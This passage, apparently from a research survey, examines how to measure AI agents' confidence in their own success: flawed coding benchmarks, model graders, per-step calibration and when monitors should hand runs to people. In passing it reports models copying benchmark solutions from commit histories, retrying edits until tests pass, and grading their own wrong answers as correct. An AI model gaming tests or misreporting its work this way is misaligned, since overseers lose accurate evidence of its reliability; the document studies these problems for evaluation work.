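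Santilli and colleagues list several reservations about using a language model as the grader. The verdicts may change with the grading model and the prompt, and a grader that works on short factual answers may not work on summaries or translations. Grading with a model also takes far more computation than matching words. Their most serious worry is about using the same model to grade the answers and to supply the confidence. A model that wrongly calls a drug safe may give the claim 95% confidence and then mark it correct. Including a reference answer in the grader's prompt makes this less likely, and they expect the effect to be small while graders rarely err. The problem could take a subtler form when a model states its own confidence, since an assured style might raise both the stated number and the chance that the grader passes the answer. They suggest this possibility but do not test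 it.

A grader's high agreement with people can also hide a large error in measured accuracy on difficult questions. If a model gets 5% of an expert-level test right, and a grader passes 98% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, the grader agrees with the truth about 95% of the time. Yet the measured accuracy is nearly 10%, and about half of the answers the grader passes are wrong. An evaluator who reports only the 95% omits the most important figure for such a test, the rate at which the grader passes wrong answers.

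### Tests that reject good work

Benchmarks for software agents usually grade with a test suite instead of a model. In SWE-bench, each problem comes from a real issue in an open-source Python project. The agent sees the issue and the code, and its patch has to pass hidden tests that check that the issue is fixed and that nothing else broke. In 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems selected from 1,699 candidates, each reviewed by three engineers.

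The review missed a lot. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) withdrew support for the benchmark. Its audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that the issue never mentioned. One test for the tool pylint imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name failed.
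- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra work. One problem in the mathematics library SymPy described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI picked because a model kept failing them. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500, and nobody audited the rest in the same way.

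A test like pylint's makes a justified 95% confidence look like overconfidence. Contamination has the opposite effect. Models' training data included some of these projects' code and release notes, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not clearly ask for, and the model recalled from the release notes that a later version had introduced it. An agent in that position can be rightly confident about the benchmark, but its confidence would not indicate how well it does on a private codebase.

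OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. An automated pipeline, with a researcher making the final judgment, flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks, and a separate panel of engineers flagged 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, by another auditor, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

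Kaddour and colleagues drew their 100 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro, so some of the overconfidence they found may come from faulty tests. If 30 of those tasks rejected every correct patch, GPT-5.2-Codex would have solved 35 of the 70 sound tasks, or 50%. Assuming its reviewers were equally confident on the sound tasks, their mean forecast of 73% would be 23 points too high instead of 38. The same calculation lowers the gap from 55 to 46 points for Gemini 3 Pro and from 34 to 22 for Claude Opus 4.5. The real correction is probably smaller, because some of the broken tasks accept incomplete fixes instead.

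Faulty tests explain much less of the weak discrimination. If the model would have solved half of the broken tasks too, the formula for AUROC gives a factor of 0.77, so a measured AUROC of 0.58 would correspond to a true one of about 0.60. The reviewers would still have had great difficulty telling good patches from bad ones.

### Asking whether a maintainer would merge it

Maintainers may also reject work that passes the tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or did not fix the issue. Averaged over the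 models, the test pass rate was 35 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate. An agent whose average forecast matched its test pass rate would therefore have had a signed gap of +35 points against the maintainers' decisions.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which reduces the gap between the test pass rate and the acceptance rate to 24 points. This is the earlier correction formula with $q_1$ = 0.68 and $q_0$ = 1. It assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch, and that they reject good patches from models and people equally often. Neither assumption is certain. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human developers can usually revise a patch after a review.

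The share of flawed tasks may greatly overstate the share of wrong verdicts, because a model can fail an unfair test with a patch that is wrong anyway. OpenAI's audit checked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, not whether they had. When METR's maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests, they found valid work on only one issue out of 27. The two results may also differ because METR's sample came from only three projects and OpenAI had chosen problems that were likely to have faulty tests.

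FrontierCode, a benchmark by the company Cognition, turns the maintainer's standard into a repeatable test. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each task. A maintainer divides the requirements into blockers, which a patch must meet to be merged, and lesser points of quality. A patch passes if it meets every blocker and otherwise scores zero.

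Several kinds of check determine whether a patch meets the requirements. The agent's own tests have to fail on the original code, which shows that they detect the problem. Limits on the size and location of the changes catch patches that touch too much. Before the hidden tests run, a language model adapts them to the names the agent chose, which avoids the `get_annotation` problem. A language model also reviews qualities such as readability.

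Some of the blockers concern more than whether the program works. In one task, the agent had to send all warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through it and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, but the patch failed because a later change to the function would have affected only the first line. Whether 90% confidence in this patch would be overconfident depends on whether the agent was forecasting that the program would work or that the maintainer would accept the change.

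Lu and colleagues state that their grading has 81% fewer errors than SWE-bench Pro, but they describe the figure once as a reduction in false positives (wrong solutions that pass) and once as a reduction in misclassifications of both kinds. It is also the developer's own comparison. Even if it is right, the standard itself can move. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) adds stricter requirements and larger tasks, and the same models score much lower:

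| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |

These are weighted scores, not shares of tasks passed, so subtracting them from a mean confidence isn't valid. A calibration test on FrontierCode would require the pass rate. A forecaster fitted to version 1.1 would probably need refitting for version 2.0.

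The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives agents real freelance projects, and people judge whether the result is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. This suits work that no test suite can check, such as a video. However, the same video could pass against a mediocre professional and fail against an excellent one, so a forecast of whether the agent will pass is partly a forecast of how good the professional is.

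### Passing by luck

A patch can also pass after a run that gives little reason to trust the agent. In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,136 passing runs by eight models on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks and classified 10.7% of them as lucky passes. They labelled each action as exploring, changing code, checking the result or bookkeeping. For each task, they merged several passing runs into a graph of routes known to work, leaving out the run being scored. A run scored well if it covered the steps of a known route in a sensible order without much backtracking or blind repetition. Passing runs that scored below 47 out of 100 counted as lucky.

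The 122 lucky passes were of five types:

| What happened | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated similar attempts until one worked | 42 |
| The fix was incomplete, but the tests did not catch it | 41 |
| The agent made a short fix and never checked it | 19 |
| The agent took an unusual but valid route | 15 |
| The agent explored at great length without focus | 5 |

Only the 41 incomplete fixes, 3.6% of the passing runs, are clear grading errors. Sahoo and colleagues call all the lucky patches correct, which contradicts their own description of the incomplete fixes. The 15 valid routes look more like errors in the scoring method than luck. In the other three types, the patch may be correct, and a forecaster who gave it a high probability deserves full credit.

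These runs matter more for predicting a fresh attempt. An agent that tries similar edits until one passes may run out of attempts next time, so its single success is weaker evidence of skill than a direct solution. The share of lucky passes also varied greatly between models with good pass rates. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 88% of its runs, and 0.5% of those passes were lucky. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77%, and 18.7% of those passes were lucky. Where a repeated attempt could do harm, such as by sending a second payment, how an agent reached its result may matter as much as the result.

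### Labelling single steps

Checking step confidence requires a correctness label for every step, and few benchmarks provide these labels. Oh and colleagues surveyed 44 agent benchmarks and found four that evaluate every turn: Agent-as-a-Judge, API-Bank, Clembench and Mind2Web. Another ten check intermediate milestones, and the remaining 30 evaluate only the whole run. Whichever rule defines a good step, an evaluator can get the labels from people, a planner or repeated continuations of the run.

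People can label steps in any environment, but slowly. Runs can exceed a hundred steps, and Oh and colleagues estimate that a person may need a couple of hours just to understand a task's rules. Using a strong model instead saves that time, but on long runs it can cost more than many researchers can afford, and it brings back the problems of model graders. High agreement between annotators can also be misleading. In the AgentLens study, five engineers and two models agreed 96% of the time, but they were labelling what kind of action each step was. It is much harder to judge whether buying the Stansted ticket was a mistake, and people who don't know about the meeting near Heathrow can reasonably disagree.

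A planner like the one Lin and colleagues used for household tasks gives labels that are easy to produce, repeatable, and exact relative to a chosen rule. In that study, the measured dependence between steps changed about elevenfold with the rule. A planner may also have information that the agent lacks. If the saltshaker is in the left cabinet, a planner with access to the simulator's full state will label a walk to the right cabinet as wrong, even if the agent had good reason to look there first. The agent can still be calibrated against such labels by giving the walk a 50% chance of being correct, but a "wrong" label doesn't show that it decided badly. Most real tasks also have no planner to provide labels.

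Repeated continuations, the rollouts described earlier, require no knowledge of the right route, but their estimates are noisy. If an action lowers the chance of success from 70% to 60%, ten continuations before it and ten after give a standard error of about 21 percentage points for the difference, too large to detect the drop reliably. Reducing the standard error to 5 points takes about 180 continuations on each side. Testing every step of a 20-step run this way takes 3,780 continuations, with 180 at the start and 180 after each step.

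An evaluator who only wants to check success forecasts doesn't need such precision. The final outcomes of many runs are enough to test whether forecasts of 70% come true 70% of the time. Repeated continuations are worth running when someone wants to know which action caused the run to fail.

### Tasks without an agreed answer

All these methods depend on there being a correct verdict that a good enough grader would find. But competent people may disagree about the same legal strategy, market report or program design. The 68% acceptance rate for patches that projects had already merged suggests how large the disagreement can be. Each patch had only one reviewer, so METR cannot show whether the maintainers would disagree with one another. Any group of maintainers might have split over a rejected patch, or standards might have changed since the project merged it.

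If disagreement is real, a probability of success has no meaning until someone specifies whose judgment counts. Suppose 70% of qualified reviewers would accept a patch:

| Event | Correct forecast |
|---|---|
| One randomly chosen reviewer accepts it | 0.70 |
| At least two of three reviewers accept it | 0.78 |
| Most of a panel of 101 reviewers accept it | almost 1 |

If 70% of reviewers would accept a patch, an agent that reports 95% confidence is overconfident about the verdict of one random reviewer and slightly underconfident about the majority verdict of a large panel. The choice of verdict also limits how well any forecaster can score. Against one random reviewer's verdict, the best possible forecast for this patch still has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Evaluators often settle disagreements between annotators by majority vote and discard the individual votes, so they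 can't score forecasts of a single reviewer's verdict. If they kept the votes, they could compare a forecast of 0.7 directly with the share of reviewers who accepted the work.

A rubric, a written list of requirements, reduces disagreement by settling in advance what counts. FrontierCode tested its rubrics by checking whether a deliberately wrong solution could pass and whether a valid but unusual one could fail. It also required rubric writers to produce four solutions of different quality, to make sure the scores separated them. With a rubric, an agent can be calibrated about whether its work meets the listed requirements, but calibration data on the rubric can't establish that meeting them makes the work good.

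For other tasks, the outcome is known only later. A patch may fail only when traffic peaks in December, and a business plan can't be judged until the business has tried it. Suppose an agent gives 90% confidence to each of 100 patches, and users report faults in 5 of them within a month and in 20 within a year. The agent looks underconfident by 5 points after a month and overconfident by 10 after a year. A forecast therefore needs a deadline, as in "nobody will have to undo this change within 90 days". The evaluator has to wait until every patch has reached its deadline, because counting only the cases that resolve early would overrepresent whichever outcome shows up sooner.

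Late outcomes also tend to reach the evaluator selectively. If a company's engineers investigate every patch below 60% confidence and only glance at the rest, they will find most of the faults in the first group and miss many in the second. High confidence will then look nearly always justified in the records. As with the grader swayed by assured writing, the chance of missing a fault depends on the confidence. The engineers could estimate how many faults the records omit by investigating a random sample of the high-confidence patches just as thoroughly.

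## Scoring confidence while a run is in progress

Once an evaluator knows whether a run succeeded, they can score every success forecast the agent gave along the way. Suppose the booking agent forecast 60% on reading the request, 90% after the fare search and 85% just before paying. If the ticket passes the test, the evaluator scores all three forecasts against an outcome of 1. The evaluator can then pool the forecasts from all runs and compute the usual ECE.

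The pooled figure can mislead. Forecasts from the same run share one outcome, so forty of them are much weaker evidence than forty forecasts from separate runs. Long runs also contribute more forecasts than short ones, and only some runs reach the late steps, often because the agent is struggling and keeps trying. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B completed 31.7% of its runs, but Lin and colleagues report that only 11.0% of its forecasts came from those runs. If it had forecast 32% at every step, it would have matched its completion rate but looked overconfident by 21 percentage points in the pooled data.

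### From pooled error to signed gaps

Lin and colleagues propose a measure called trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE), where a checkpoint is a point in the run at which the evaluator records a forecast. Their protocol works as follows:

1. Choose the checkpoints by a rule that ignores the forecasts, such as "after every step". If the forecasts normally decide when to stop a run, switch that off for the test, because it would also decide which runs reach the late steps.
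2. Pair every forecast with the final outcome of its run, pool the pairs from all runs and compute their ECE in the usual way. The result is the TC-ECE.
3. Compute the same error separately for each step number, and report the average, the worst value and the number of forecasts at each step.
4. Report the signed gap at each step, using the success rate of the runs that got that far.
5. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole runs.
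6. Compare the forecasts with a baseline that knows only the step number.

Steps 3 and 4 are needed because errors in opposite directions can cancel out when forecasts are pooled. Suppose an agent forecasts a 70% chance of success at every checkpoint in 100 runs. Eighty runs end after one forecast, and all of them succeed. The other 20 runs continue for five more forecasts each, and half of those runs succeed.

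| Checkpoints | Forecasts | Mean forecast | Success rate | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 | 0.70 | 0.90 | −0.20 |
| Late | 100 | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| Pooled | 200 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |

TC-ECE is zero, although the forecast is off by 20 points at every step. Lin and colleagues also report a version that gives each run the same total weight. In this example, that version would compare 70% with a success rate of 90% and give an error of 0.20, but with other numbers its errors could cancel too.

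The example also shows why the protocol resamples whole runs. The 100 late forecasts come from only 20 runs. An evaluator who treated them as independent would put the late success rate at 50%, plus or minus 10 points, when the margin should be about 22. To resample, the evaluator draws runs at random with replacement, keeps each run's forecasts together, recomputes the scores, and repeats this thousands of times. If a method has parameters fitted to the data, the evaluator has to refit the method in every resample. In one of the tests below, refitting roughly doubled the width of the intervals for the fitted methods.

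### A baseline that doesn't know when the run will end

The baseline in step 6 is a logistic regression that predicts success from the number of steps taken so far. A run that is still going after forty steps has often gone wrong, so the step count is informative even without a forecast from the agent. A stated forecast is worth collecting only if it improves on predictions made from the step count alone.

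This baseline should not include the run's final length, because a person watching an agent at step 3 doesn't know whether it will stop at step 4 or step 40. The final length also reveals much about the result, so a baseline that included it would make nearly any forecast made without it look useless. When Lin and colleagues tested an agent on HotpotQA with a limit of six steps, 77% of the runs that ended after three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of the 15 runs that reached the limit. Adding the final length to the baseline raised its AUROC from 0.56 to 0.65. With Qwen3.5-9B on ALFWorld, adding it lowered the baseline's Brier score of 0.168 by 0.165, because failed runs tend to continue to the limit of 50 steps.

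Charts that show calibration by the fraction of a run completed also require the run's final length, and they can reverse a result. On HotpotQA, the agent was underconfident at step 1 but overconfident in the first quarter of its runs. The first-quarter result includes only runs of four steps or more, because the first step of a three-step run is already a third of the way through. There were 55 of these longer runs, and about two thirds of them failed.

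### Three hundred HotpotQA questions

The HotpotQA agent was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. It could search for a page by title or submit an answer, and at every step it stated the probability that its final answer would be right. It gave 954 of these forecasts across 300 questions and answered 65.7% of the questions correctly.

The pooled error was 0.125, with a 95% interval of 0.102 to 0.165. The forecasts at each step look quite different:

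| Step | Signed gap | Signed gap after recalibration | Success rate | Mean forecast | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.166 | −0.072 | 66% | 49% | 300 |
| 2 | −0.025 | −0.027 | 66% | 63% | 299 |
| 3 | +0.163 | +0.014 | 68% | 84% | 256 |
| 4 | +0.278 | +0.263 | 35% | 62% | 55 |
| 5 | +0.283 | +0.316 | 28% | 56% | 29 |
| 6 | +0.320 | +0.414 | 13% | 45% | 15 |

Over the first three steps, the success rate hardly changed, so the gap between confidence and success rate moved because the agent's confidence rose. After that, its confidence fell, but the success rate of the remaining runs fell further. The late overconfidence therefore arose partly because the runs still in progress were less likely to succeed, and the agent lowered its forecasts too little to match.

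The samples from the later steps are small. Steps 4 to 6 supply 99 forecasts from 55 runs, and only two of the 15 runs in the last row succeeded. The drift is still well supported, because the signed gap was 0.381 higher over steps 4 to 6 than over steps 1 and 2 (interval 0.248 to 0.505), and the difference was positive in all 5,000 resamples.

The worst error at a single step was much less informative, because the worst of several small samples tends to look bad by chance. It was 0.289, or 2.3 times the pooled error. When Lin and colleagues simulated a forecaster that was perfectly calibrated at every step, with the same number of forecasts at each, the typical ratio was 2.2, so the observed ratio is weak evidence of drift. They had also left out steps with fewer than 30 forecasts, which removed steps 5 and 6, where the gaps were largest. A signed gap needs far less data than a binned error,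 so an evaluator can report it for small groups as long as the group sizes appear beside it.

Recalibration can improve a pooled score while making forecasts worse at some steps. The researchers fitted a single curve that converts stated forecasts into observed success rates, using isotonic regression, which only requires that a higher forecast never maps to a lower probability. The pooled error fell to 0.028, which looks close to perfect, but the gaps between forecasts and success rates grew at steps 5 and 6. This happened because the curve doesn't take the step number into account. Most forecasts near 50% occurred at step 1, where they were too low, so the curve raised them at every step, including step 6, where they were already too high. Collecting more labelled runs would not solve this. Fitting the curve to 25 runs improved the pooled error in about three quarters of resamples, and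 200 runs almost always improved it, but a single curve can't raise a forecast at step 1 and lower the same forecast at step 6.

### Does the forecast beat the step number?

On the same questions, the step-number baseline had a pooled error of 0.046, a Brier score of 0.228 and an AUROC of 0.56. The agent's raw forecasts had a pooled error of 0.125, a Brier score of 0.251 and an AUROC of 0.59, so they ranked runs slightly better but gave worse probabilities. Always forecasting the average success rate of the pooled forecasts, about 63%, would have given a Brier score of 0.234.

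None of these differences is secure. Lin and colleagues made twelve comparisons with the baseline and applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. Five differences were significant before the correction and two after it, both in AUROC. Those two were for the baseline that was given the final length and for the running product of the agent's step confidences, which had an AUROC of 0.63. Part of the product's result may again come from the step number, since the product shrinks as a run gets longer.

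The researchers repeated the test on Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same questions and prompts. It answered more questions correctly (71.7%), but its pooled error was twice as large, at 0.248. It was overconfident at every step, with a signed gap of +0.245 early in the runs and +0.608 late, though the late figure is based on only 13 forecasts and has an interval of 0.333 to 0.843. Because the errors all had the same sign, they barely cancelled out, and the pooled error was close to the early gap.

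Gemini's runs averaged 2.7 steps, so the step number barely predicted the outcome, and the baseline's AUROC was 0.495. Gemini's forecasts ranked the runs better than the baseline but had a worse Brier score, and both differences remained significant after correction for six comparisons. The forecasts were more useful than the step count for choosing which answers to check, but the probabilities themselves were not reliable.

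### Fifty-step household tasks

ALFWorld gives a better test of long runs than HotpotQA. Over steps 1 to 10, Qwen3.5-9B was underconfident about completing the task, with a signed gap of −0.117, but over steps 41 to 50 it was overconfident, with a gap of +0.420. Llama-3.1-8B was overconfident in both ranges, with gaps of +0.301 and +0.832. The late figures are much more reliable than HotpotQA's because about half of Qwen's runs and two thirds of Llama's failed, mostly after many steps. Resampling whole games gives intervals that extend at most 0.06 either side of the late gaps.

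An agent that judges its progress well would still produce this pattern if it ignored the approaching step limit. An agent that needs ten more steps but has only five left will fail, even if its approach is sound.

Each cell gives the pooled error, the Brier score and the AUROC:

| Forecast | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the agent | 0.209, 0.300, 0.53 | 0.650, 0.595, 0.29 |
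| The same, recalibrated | 0.008, 0.196, 0.55 | under 0.001, 0.098, 0.50 |
| Product of step confidences | 0.193, 0.221, 0.73 | 0.093, 0.109, 0.66 |
| Step number only | 0.021, 0.168, 0.76 | 0.009, 0.089, 0.77 |

The stated forecasts did worse than the step number on all three measures for both models, and all six differences remained significant after the correction. Recalibration reduced the pooled error to the baseline's level but left the Brier score and the AUROC significantly worse. For Llama, it reduced the error by setting every forecast to about 11%, the average for the pooled data, so the forecasts did not distinguish one run from another. The product of step confidences ranked Qwen's runs about as well as the step number did but was worse in every other comparison.

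Llama's AUROC of 0.29 is well below chance, and Lin and colleagues conclude that a monitor would do better to ignore its forecasts than to trust them. The figure doesn't quite establish that, because it pools forecasts from different steps. Suppose an agent forecasts 60% during the first ten steps of every run and 90% after that. Successful runs tend to end early, so they contribute mostly 60s, and failed runs mostly 90s. The AUROC would be far below 0.5, even though the forecasts at any given step would be the same for all runs. Llama's forecasts may likewise be misleading only when compared across steps.

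The baseline gives every run at step 20 the same forecast, so its AUROC at that step is exactly 0.5. Its AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen comes entirely from comparing early steps with late ones. Someone supervising ten agents that have all reached step 20 could not use the baseline to decide which one to check.

### Hard tasks and bad attempts

A high forecast may precede success because the task is easy, because this attempt is going well, or because of the point the run has reached. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* separates these effects by restricting which forecasts it compares. Comparing only attempts at the same task removes the effect of task difficulty, and comparing only the first few steps removes most of the effect of the point reached, since nearly every run has those steps.

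The method needs several attempts at each task, and it can use only tasks with both a success and a failure. For an untrained Qwen2.5-7B agent on ALFWorld, these are the AUROCs over the first three steps:

| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All forecasts pooled | 0.69 |
| Average forecast per task, between tasks | 0.83 |
| Attempts at the same task | 0.61 |
| Step number only, all runs pooled | 0.50 |

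Over complete runs, the step number predicted the outcome better than the agent's confidence did, as in the study by Lin and colleagues. In the first three steps, the step number was no better than chance, while the agent's confidence was still informative. Those early forecasts mostly reflected which tasks were hard. The evidence that the agent could tell a good attempt from a bad one on the same task is weak, because only 20 tasks had both successful and failed attempts, and the interval around the score of 0.61 runs from 0.52 to 0.70.

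A supervisor deciding whether to restart a run needs to know whether the task is beyond the agent or only this attempt has gone wrong. A new attempt will probably fail in the first case but may succeed in the second.

### Halfway through a search

Larger models also give weak forecasts in the middle of a run, at least when they search the web. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters on BrowseComp, its Chinese version and Humanity's Last Exam. The agents could make up to 80 tool calls and stated their confidence with each one. The average AUROC of that confidence was 0.60 halfway through the runs, still below 0.70 at 90% of the way, and 0.85 at the end. At the halfway point, neither token probabilities nor classifiers that combined five signals did better.

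Li and colleagues found that calibration improved towards the end of a run, with ECE falling from 0.46 halfway through to 0.34 at completion, whereas the HotpotQA and ALFWorld results showed late overconfidence. Both patterns can occur in the same agent, depending on how progress is measured. Li and colleagues measured it as a share of the final length, so every run they analysed was included at every point and the success rate stayed at 31%. The ECE fell because mean confidence dropped from 77% to 65%. When results are grouped by step number, easy runs finish early and drop out, so the success rate also falls. Only the step number is known while the agent is working.

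Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to agents changing direction. In 87% of the BrowseComp runs, the agent abandoned at least one line of search, often with words such as "let me try a different approach". The correlation between confidence and outcome was below 0.15 before the last such change and rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 within five steps after it. However, the steps after the last change are also closer to the end of the run, when the agent may already have found the answer, so this comparison can't separate the two explanations. Their account also suggests that early confidence scores refer to a line of search that the agent later drops. If so, the correlation is weak partly because those scores predict whether that line of search will succeed but are compared with the outcome of the whole run.

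Results on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, support their explanation better. Actions in these tasks change files, which makes it harder to start over, and agents changed direction less often. Halfway through a run, confidence had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested.

### Measuring the chance itself

All these scores compare a probability with a single 0 or 1, which is a noisy way to check a forecast at one particular step. In software tasks, an evaluator can instead estimate the chance of success at that step by continuing the run from there repeatedly. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this for 47 failed runs of Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Verified. In one run, 9 of 32 continuations from just before the agent's sixth step succeeded. At that step the agent searched for the wrong piece of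 code, and none of 32 continuations from after it succeeded. A forecast of 28% would have been about right before the step and much too high after it, but both forecasts would get the same score if they were compared only with the original run's outcome.

In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop came no later than the agent's first edit, so a good forecast would often have to fall before there was any patch to judge. In 30 runs, the loss was spread over many steps, and no single step accounted for most of it. Shen and colleagues used these curves to test models that try to locate an agent's first mistake, but the same data would also work for scoring forecasts. The obstacle is the amount of computation, since each run took an average of 331 continuations. The researchers also had to drop about a quarter of the runs they tried because replaying the recorded commands did not reproduce the original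 results exactly.

### A proposal tested on modest agents

The tests by Lin and colleagues can't show how well the strongest current agents forecast their own success. Their long runs used only models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, in a text simulation with a 50-step limit. They tested one leading commercial model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and only on short factual questions. Late overconfidence appeared in all four of their combinations of model and task, and Barkan and colleagues saw Claude Sonnet models become more overconfident during coding tasks. But GPT-4o became much less overconfident during the same coding tasks, so overconfidence doesn't always grow during a run.

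TC-ECE is a proposal, which Lin and colleagues describe as "not an established standard". *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) instead reduces each run to its last, average or lowest confidence, and then computes an ordinary ECE. Each run then counts once, which removes the problems of shared outcomes and unequal lengths. But the evaluator has to wait for the run to end, and an average can hide that an agent's confidence starts too low and finishes too high.

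Comparing such measures properly would take a shared collection of runs from several kinds of task. Lin and colleagues found no such collection in the literature up to July 2026.

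## Using confidence to act, ask or stop, and training models to report it

Suppose the booking agent has found a flight and has to decide whether to buy the ticket. A successful booking is worth 1, and a failed one costs 4 because the traveller loses the fare and misses the meeting. If the chance of success is $p$, buying has an expected value of

$$p - 4(1-p) = 5p - 4$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.8. The agent may also be able to hand the booking over to a person. If that is worth 0.2 after paying for the person's time, buying is better only when $5p-4$ exceeds 0.2, which means $p$ above 0.84. In general, if success is worth $G$, failure costs $L$ and the best alternative is worth $H$, the agent should act when

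$$p > \frac{H+L}{G+L}$$

Lin and colleagues trace rules of this kind to Chow, who worked out in 1970 when a classifier should decline to answer.

The rule requires calibrated probabilities. An agent that states 90% expects to gain 0.5 by buying, but if such bookings succeed only 75% of the time, it loses 0.25 on average. The rule also requires the costs. At a 70% chance of success, the right choice depends on how bad a failure would be:

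| Cost of failure | Value of continuing | Value of handing over | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55 | 0.2 | Continue |
| 4 | 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5 | 0.2 | Hand over |

Asking a question can be better than acting or stopping. Suppose asking the traveller which airport to use raises the chance of success to 95%, with a penalty of 0.05 for the annoyance. Even if the penalty for failure is 4, asking is worth 0.95 − 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.70.

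### The value of intervening

The value of handing a task to a person depends on what has gone wrong, though the examples so far treated it as fixed. Suppose two runs each have a 30% chance of success. In run A, the agent is using the search tool badly, and a person would find a suitable flight 90% of the time. In run B, nearly every suitable flight has sold out, so a person would do no better than the agent. Suppose also that success scores 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, and that a handover subtracts 0.1 from the score.

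| Choice | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Hand over | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| Quit | 0 | 0 |

The value of intervening is the difference in expected utility between intervening and continuing, given the history $h$ of the run:

$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{intervene}, h] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{continue}, h]$$

For a handover, it is +1.1 in run A and −0.1 in run B. Both runs have a 70% risk of failure, so a monitor that receives only that figure has to treat them the same way.

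In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in ALFWorld, the simulation of household tasks. They replayed runs up to a chosen point and tried each option from there: letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert that knows the solution, and quitting. They then trained simple models to choose an option using the information visible at that point. They kept the features and the type of model the same and changed only the quantity the model learned to predict. They compared the models by regret, the average shortfall from the best of the options they tried.

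| Quantity predicted | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether continuing fails | 0.513 |
| Utility of continuing | 0.451 |
| Utility of handing over minus utility of continuing | 0.152 |
| Whether a handover succeeds | 0.124 |
| Utility of handing over | 0.094 |
| Utilities of handing over and of continuing, separately | 0.069 |

The difference between the two utilities did worse as a target than some others because it can't show whether both are negative, in which case the agent should quit, as in run B. Among the points with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was the best action in 46% and quitting in 48%.

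Recalibrating the agent's confidence with Platt scaling cut its ECE from 0.463 to 0.006 but left regret at 0.318, because the scaling keeps the order of the scores and the researchers chose new thresholds afterwards. Someone who calculates a threshold from costs, like the 0.84 above, instead of tuning it on outcomes still needs accurate probabilities.

The advantage held on 300 new household tasks in which GPT-5.4 could take over from a small agent. A controller trained on the outcomes of interventions handed over 35% of the runs and succeeded on 45%, while one triggered by predicted failure handed over 48% and succeeded on 37%. However, the better controller's average utility was only 0.030 above that of quitting every task at the start. The gains were also small on school mathematics and HotpotQA, where the intervention was the model checking its own answer.

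### Interruptions that do harm

An intervention can also ruin a run that would have succeeded. Let $f$ be an agent's failure rate without intervention, $r$ the share of failures that intervening turns into successes, and $d$ the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate changes by

$$f r - (1-f)d$$

so intervening helps only if $f$ is above $d/(r+d)$.

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) used this condition to explain why a good failure predictor can make agents worse. They trained a small model to predict failure from an agent's steps, and its AUROC on held-out tasks was 0.94. When the predicted risk of failure was above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On HotpotQA, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 64% to between 35% and 39%, depending on the version of the system. No version improved any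 of the three agents on HotpotQA or GAIA.

ALFWorld was different because the agents nearly always failed. In a pilot with Qwen3-8B on 50 tasks, $f$ was 89%, $r$ about 12% and $d$ about 56%. The break-even failure rate was therefore 82%, and the formula predicted a gain of just under 5 percentage points. The largest gain on the full set of 202 tasks was 2.8 points. The 56% is a rough estimate because the agent solved only about five tasks in each pass. Two uninterrupted runs of the same agent can also end differently, so both $r$ and $d$ include some chance variation.

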